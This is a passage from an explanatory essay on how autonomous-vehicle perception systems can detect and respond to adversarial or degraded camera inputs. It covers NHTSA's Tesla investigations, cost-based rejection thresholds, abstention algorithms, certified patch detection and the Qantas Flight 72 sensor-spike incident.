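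A companion NHTSA document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), records Tesla's much stronger claim, made in April 2025, that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" method that eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know which cars had received the updated detection system.

The two investigations are a poor basis for comparing the danger of missing a problem with the danger of reacting to one that isn't there, because they collected their cases differently. The braking inquiry began with drivers' complaints and found about 25,900 incidents and no collisions. The visibility inquiry, which found nine crashes and a death, began with crash reports, so every case in its initial group was a crash by definition. Cases in which FSD gave no warning in fog and nothing happened would mostly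 go unreported. NHTSA also thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of the crashes themselves.

Neither set of figures gives a false-alarm rate or a detection rate, because neither inquiry counted the times when the cars behaved correctly.

Fog and glare are also far more common than attacks, so at the same error rates, more of a visibility detector's alarms would be correct. If the view is poor in 1 frame in 100, a detector with the clean-link error rates from the earlier table would be right in 70% of its alarms. With those error rates, nearly all its alarms would be false if it were looking for rare attacks.

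In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the missing numbers. It requested counts of correct, false and missed detections for two versions of Tesla's visibility software, along with the thresholds they used. It also asked about every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates had changed how often the system missed real problems.

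In the letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether Tesla had tested the effect on drivers. A quieter alert may make false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also take longer to notice a real problem. For each kind of poor visibility, the agency asked how long the system takes to recognise the problem, how soon it alerts the driver, and how much time the driver then has before FSD disengages. It gave Tesla until August 12, 2026, to respond.

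## Alternatives to discarding the input

Besides acting on a suspicious input or discarding it, a system can take another reading, keep using an older one, rely more on other sensors, or carry on more cautiously. The best choice depends on how likely an attack is and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an input is adversarial, given everything the system knows. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of acting on an adversarial input and $C_{\text{FA}}$ the cost of rejecting a legitimate one. Acting on the input has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{FA}}$. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

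$$p > \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

This assumes that rejecting an attack has no cost. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces research on classifiers that can abstain to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Chow's model assigns a small fixed cost $c$ to every rejection, as Yu and Blanchard (2026) point out in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*. Under this model, rejecting an input is better than accepting it when $p > c/C_{\text{miss}}$, where $p$ is the probability that the input is adversarial and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of accepting an attack. The model suits a car better if an attacker can do harm just by making the car reject a sign.

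The table applies the first rule to a car, using invented costs. The last two columns show, for two of the base rates used earlier, how much a flag would have to raise the odds of an attack to justify rejecting the input.

| Situation and fallback | $C_{\text{FA}}$ | $C_{\text{miss}}$ | Reject if $p$ is above | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in 540,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, wait for the next frame | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 times | 540 times |
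| Moving, brake hard | 200 | 10,000 | 2% | 200 times | 10,800 times |
| Moving, keep the last sign | 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 times | 270 times |

How readily a car should reject a suspicious frame can depend more on its fallback than on whether it is moving. A parked car about to pull out loses almost nothing by waiting a tenth of a second, so it should reject a frame on slight suspicion. On a motorway, a missed attack does ten times as much harm, but the threshold for hard braking is 20 times higher than the parked car's because a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision. If the moving car can keep the last sign it read instead of braking, its threshold should be lower than the parked car's.

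A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. With the rates that Yousefi and Debroy measured on a clean link, that ratio is $94.5/0.4$, or about 236. A factor that large would justify all three responses if 1 frame in 10,000 were adversarial, but none of them if 1 in 540,000 were. With the noisy-link rates, a flag multiplies the odds by only 3.2, which isn't enough to justify any of the responses at either attack rate.

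The engineer rarely knows $p$ well enough to apply the rule with confidence. Nobody has a reliable count of attacks on cars, and attackers choose when and where to strike, so past frequencies may not hold. An anomaly score isn't a probability, and to convert it into one, the engineer needs to know how often attacks and legitimate inputs produce that score. Both rates can change, because attackers may adapt to the threshold and weather affects the scores of legitimate inputs.

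### Charging for rejection during training

Under Tramèr's definition, a robust detector may reject any altered input without penalty, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this overlooks the downside of rejection. If a car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign that it could have read, a person may have to step in and adjust the speed.

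CCAT, an earlier method that rejects inputs it classifies with low confidence, is an extreme case. On handwritten digits, it rejected only 1.82% of clean pictures, and by the usual measure its accuracy was 75.5% under attacks that changed brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for 99.3% of the digits, a change of 0.02 or less could make CCAT reject the picture.

Chen and colleagues therefore make the cost of rejection depend on the size $r$ of the change. They consider two versions, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget and a misclassification costs 1:

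$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & r \le \alpha_0\,\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^t$$

With a budget of 8 brightness steps and $t = 2$, the penalty for rejecting a picture an attacker has changed is 0.56 if the change is 2 steps and 0.06 if it is 6 steps. The penalty is set higher for small changes because a classifier should be able to label slightly altered pictures correctly, while rejection may be the best it can do with heavily altered ones.

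The CPR method rejects a picture if it lies close to the boundary between two labels. Suppose every clean picture is at least 6 steps from the boundary and the classifier rejects anything within 2 steps of it. If an attacker changes a picture by less than 4 steps, it stays more than 2 steps from the boundary on the correct side, so the classifier labels it correctly. A change of 8 steps can move a picture at most 2 steps past the boundary, where the classifier rejects it.

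A real network has no simple formula for the distance to the decision boundary, so CPR runs its own attack on each input. It searches for a tiny change that would alter the label and rejects the input if it finds one. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues let the search change each pixel value by up to 1.4 steps out of 255. They chose that limit so that CPR would reject about 5% of the clean pictures that the network labels correctly. At ten frames a second, that would be about one picture every two seconds.

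The table shows the method's average loss per image on CIFAR-10 under strong adaptive attacks that do the most harm possible within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Method | Only rejecting clean pictures costs 1 | Rejecting changes of up to 5% of the budget also costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) with CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 |

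CCAT does as badly as possible once small changes are counted. Those changes are under half a brightness step, too small for an ordinary image file to store, so the result is better evidence of CCAT's fragility than of a practical attack. CPR does better than the other methods, but an attacker can still cause the full loss on about 43% of pictures, or 78% with twice the budget.

This scheme treats a frame with natural rain on the lens as a clean input, so rejecting it should incur the full penalty. The tests included no such frames. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that noisy images often lie close to images the model misclassifies. If so, CPR would reject many more than 5% of noisy images.

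### A guarantee for any input, given a batch

CPR assumes that the attacker makes limited changes to a real picture. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker replace test inputs with anything. Their method still guarantees few errors and few wrongful rejections, but it needs a large batch of unlabelled test inputs before it can reject any.

This method needs a batch of inputs because an attacker can find one input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it a thousand times. Each copy may look ordinary on its own, and the unusual concentration of inputs in one place is visible only across the batch.

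The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier $h$ on labelled examples. It then searches for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs, and rejects the inputs where the two disagree. It repeats this on the remaining inputs until no such classifier exists. The algorithm can't stop while $h$ is still wrong on many of the accepted inputs, because the true labelling rule would agree with $h$ on the training data and disagree with it on those inputs.

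The guarantee depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the set of classifiers that the algorithm searches. This is the largest number of inputs that those classifiers can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for a threshold on a single number and 3 for a straight line that divides a plane. With $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled test inputs, the algorithm misclassifies at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of the test inputs, and it rejects at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of the original inputs, before the attacker's changes:

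$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Both limits hold together with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For $d = 10$, $\epsilon^*$ is about 17% with 10,000 examples of each kind and about 2% with a million. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, and with $d$ at a million, $\epsilon^*$ is still 25% after a billion examples of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of classifiers the error cannot shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, so a better algorithm couldn't improve the basic rate much.

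The theorem also assumes that some classifier in the set labels everything correctly, and that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the legitimate inputs. Benign noise that is missing from the training data breaks the second assumption. If the training data contain no rain and a tenth of a car's frames are rainy, the system can reject every rainy frame without violating the guarantee. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. Their algorithm rejected mostly capitals, which were unfamiliar but not malicious.

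The method needs a batch of thousands of images, so it is too slow for a moving car but suits tasks that allow a delay, such as a daily check of images uploaded to a website.

### Learning from one input at a time

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a system that must decide on each input as it arrives. Each input is either clean or inserted by an attacker, who can choose any input. The system predicts one of two labels or abstains, and then learns the correct label. It is penalized for every wrong prediction and for abstaining on a clean input, but not for abstaining on an attacker's input.

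Suppose a system must learn an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, where every number above the cut-off is labelled "yes". If it has seen that 0.3 is a "no" and 0.6 is a "yes", it can predict safely outside the gap between them and abstain inside it. An attacker who inserts numbers inside the gap only helps the system narrow it. The system never makes a mistake, and over $T$ rounds it wrongly abstains at most $2\ln T$ times on average. For an hour of video at ten frames a second, $T$ is 36,000 and the limit is 21.

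That strategy abstains far too often in more complicated problems, so Goel and colleagues designed one that sometimes risks a mistake to learn from it. It tracks which classifiers are consistent with the labels so far and measures how varied they are. If both possible labels for the new input would each leave at least 60% of that variety, the system abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more. A mistake then removes at least 40% of the variety, so the system can't keep making mistakes for long, and it seldom abstains on clean inputs.

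The paper's upper bounds are $d^2 \ln T$ mistakes and $6d$ wrong abstentions on average. With $d = 2$, the bounds are about 42 mistakes and 12 wrong abstentions in an hour, even if the attacker supplied most of the frames.

This requires the system to know the exact distribution of clean inputs. Yu and Blanchard removed that requirement but obtained a much weaker guarantee. Their algorithm can limit both kinds of error to roughly $T^{3/4}$, or about 2,600 in an hour of 36,000 rounds, multiplied by further factors that include $d^2$. They also prove that no algorithm can keep both errors very low, even for some very simple problems with $d = 1$. On such problems, an attacker can force any system to make an average of about 6 mistakes or 95 wrong abstentions in 36,000 rounds.

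Yu and Blanchard have a guarantee for all problems with a finite $d$, but it covers only attackers who fix their inputs in advance. Their guarantee for attackers who react to the system's decisions covers only some kinds of classifier, including linear ones, and they leave the general case open.

Few of these assumptions hold for a car's camera. Consecutive frames aren't independent, and nobody tells the car the correct label after each one. The rule for penalizing abstentions also suits benign noise poorly. Goel and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs like adversarial ones and suggest that a car should hand control to the driver in weather it wasn't trained for. Abstaining in such weather would then carry no penalty, although losing the camera may do the most harm in those conditions.

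### Certified detection of patches

For stickers and other patches, a detector can come with a certificate, a proof that no attack of a specified kind can make the detector accept a wrong label. One method covers parts of the picture in turn. Suppose a picture measures 224 by 224 pixels and the attacker's patch fits into a square of 32 by 32. The detector blanks out a square of 63 by 63 pixels, runs the classifier, moves the square by 32 pixels, and repeats. With 49 positions, at least one of the squares hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The detector accepts a label only if all 49 copies get the same one.

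Suppose the classifier labels all 49 copies of the clean picture correctly, and an attacker then adds a patch. The copy in which the square hides the patch is identical to one of the clean copies, so its label is still correct, and the copies can't all agree on a wrong label. If the attacker changes the labels of any other copies, the labels disagree and the detector flags the picture.

The certificate requires the classifier to label clean pictures correctly with any part missing, which is hard if a square can cover the "2" on a "speed limit 25" sign. If blanking out each of the 49 squares changed the label of a clean picture 1% of the time, independently of the others, the detector would flag $1 - 0.99^{49}$, or about 39%, of clean pictures. Neighbouring squares overlap, so the true rate would probably be lower. A raindrop on the lens may raise it, because the drop and the blanked-out square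 would both obscure the picture. Checking ten frames a second would also take 490 runs of the classifier every second.

This certificate covers a single patch of limited size, so it doesn't apply to the separate stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign. Other certificates cover small changes spread over the whole picture. Chen and colleagues describe a method by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) that may either classify an altered input correctly or detect it, which lets it certify more inputs than a method that must always classify, especially when the changes are large. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the 2021 method had a loss of 0.533, slightly worse than the 0.500 for adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

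### Predicting errors instead of attacks

A system could also estimate whether the network is about to make a mistake, whatever the cause. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, recommend judging run-time monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions. They argue that you can't always tell whether data are safe from whether they are familiar.

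The decision rule stays the same, with $p$ now the probability of an error. Errors are much more common than attacks, so more alarms would be correct. A good error predictor would also accept a road sign that an attacker has marked with a strange pattern if the network still classifies it correctly. This would defeat some attacks that aim only to cause a rejection.

Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, trained a single detector to catch corrupted images, images of unfamiliar things, adversarial images, and ordinary images that the network misclassifies. It uses the values in the network's last hidden layer together with its output probabilities, sorted by size, and separates correct from erroneous cases with a linear boundary. The detector's AUROC was 0.973 on CIFAR-10, 0.957 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.941 on ImageNet.

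Those figures leave out noisy pictures that the network classifies correctly, which are the inputs that matter most for false alarms. Gorbett and Blanchard compared only corrupted and adversarial pictures that the network got wrong with clean pictures that it got right. The detector may have learned to recognise noise as much as error, in which case it would flag many noisy pictures that the network classifies correctly.

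The detector did well against four standard attacks, but Gorbett and Blanchard think an adaptive attacker who targeted the features it uses would probably break it. Ferreira and colleagues likewise think adversarial inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors, and they call for specific ones.

A system that doesn't distinguish attacks from benign noise also loses information that it could use later. If an attacker's first sticker fails and the network reads the sign correctly, there is no error for an error predictor to flag, so nobody removes the sticker or prepares for a better one. Even when the predictor does raise an alarm, it doesn't identify the cause, which determines whether the car's camera can be trusted again afterwards.

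### Holding the last good value

When a system flags an input, the simplest fallback is to keep using the last value it accepted. How long this remains safe depends on how fast the quantity changes. A speed limit may stay correct for kilometres, but if a car is closing on the one in front at 10 metres a second, a distance reading that is 1.2 seconds old is 12 metres too long.

An accident on October 7, 2008 shows how this fallback can fail. Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send occasional false values, or spikes, to the flight control computers. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, describes how the computers handled the spikes.

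One of the values was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The computers compared the angles from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed significantly from the other values, for 1.2 seconds the computers used a memorised value, which FlightGlobal reports was the most recent valid one. A brief spike would usually end within that time.

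The method could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because a new spike could arrive just as the protection from the last one ran out. About two minutes after the first false values, the computers acted on spikes in the angle of attack and pushed the aircraft's nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

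The ATSB found that the unit had a fault, probably triggered by a single rare event, and found no evidence of an attack. The unit had often labelled the value of one quantity as another and sent it as valid data. The other two units worked normally throughout. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which this weakness caused a pitch-down. Airbus redesigned the method afterwards.

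The dangerous spacing on Flight 72 occurred by chance, but an attacker who knew how long a hold lasted could produce it on purpose. A filter could instead require a sensor to agree with the others for some time before using it again, or stop using it after repeated spikes. That would have suited the faulty unit on Flight 72, which kept malfunctioning until someone switched it off and on again, but in a car the same rule could disable the camera for an entire rainstorm.

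### Lower weights, lower speeds and human drivers

A system that combines several sensors can reduce its reliance on a doubtful one without ignoring it completely. The usual method weights each reading by the inverse of its variance. If a camera and a radar both measure the distance to the car ahead with a standard deviation of 1 metre, each gets a weight of one half. If the anomaly score rises and the system treats the camera's standard deviation as 3 metres, the camera's weight falls to

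$$\frac{1/3^2}{1/3^2 + 1/1^2} = 0.1$$

If the system cuts the camera's weight in the combined estimate from 50% to 10%, a camera reading that is wrong by 20 metres shifts the estimate by 2 metres instead of 10. This works well for benign noise, since a noisy reading still carries some information. But an attacker who can make the reading wrong by 200 metres still shifts the estimate by 20, so the system also needs a limit on how far one sensor can move it. Averaging also doesn't work for categories such as "stop" and "speed limit 45".

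Slowing down gives the car more time to collect good frames and shortens its stopping distance. A car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, but only 33 metres from 20. Slowing gently is much safer than braking hard because the driver behind has time to react. But gentle braking takes longer to reduce the car's speed, so it helps more with fog that the car detects early than with a fake sign that appears suddenly.

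Handing control to a person adds a judgement that doesn't depend on the same software, but the person needs time to look up and understand the situation. At 30 metres a second, a car covers 150 metres in five seconds. A person can't take over for every flagged frame, so handover makes sense only when the flags persist, and the system has to drive safely until the person is ready.

A car can use these responses in order, from least to most disruptive. It might wait for another frame if an input looks slightly suspicious, keep using the last sign it recognized if the doubt continues, slow down if several frames in a row are doubtful, and then ask the driver to take over. Each response needs its own threshold.

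### Defending the whole system

A wrong label does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) argues that protection against attacks is most likely to come from the design of the whole system, since attackers have so far defeated most defences of the model itself. If an attacker makes a car read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, the car might still stop because its radar or laser sensor detects crossing traffic. It could also follow a fixed rule never to cross a blind intersection at high speed, or a driver could notice the mistake and brake.

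Such rules can be simple. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The check doesn't depend on a neural network's classification of the obstacle, so an attack on an image classifier would not affect it.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make an economic case for the same approach. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one that is less accurate by $z$. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and that attacks don't reduce the robust model's accuracy. If a share $p$ of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if $z < pA$. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust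 model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

If errors under attack cost $c_a$ and ordinary errors cost $c_n$, the same comparison gives

$$z < \frac{p\,c_a A}{(1-p)\,c_n + p\,c_a}$$

For the driver who meets one fake sign in 300 hours, $p$ is 1 in 540,000. Even if an error under attack is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one, the robust model can be at most 0.18 percentage points less accurate to be worth using. This calculation leaves out the extra computing needed for robust training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much as ordinary training.

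They recommend that most companies change the surrounding system rather than use robust models, but accept that the answer changes when attacks are common or especially expensive. A bank may recover the money from an ordinary bad loan, for example, but not from a fraudster who has moved it to an uncooperative country. The comparison also depends on the same unknown base rate as the decision rule at the start of this section.

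Backups help much less if they share a weakness. Lohn warns that attackers can compromise several systems at once or find a single point of failure. On Flight 72, two of the three air data units were sending correct values, but the method for combining all three let the third unit's false values through. A second neural network may be a poor backup for the first because attacks on one can also work on the other, as they did between Carlini and Wagner's digit classifiers. Radar has different weaknesses from a camera, so it is a better check on whether something is in the way, but it can't read the number on a speed limit sign.
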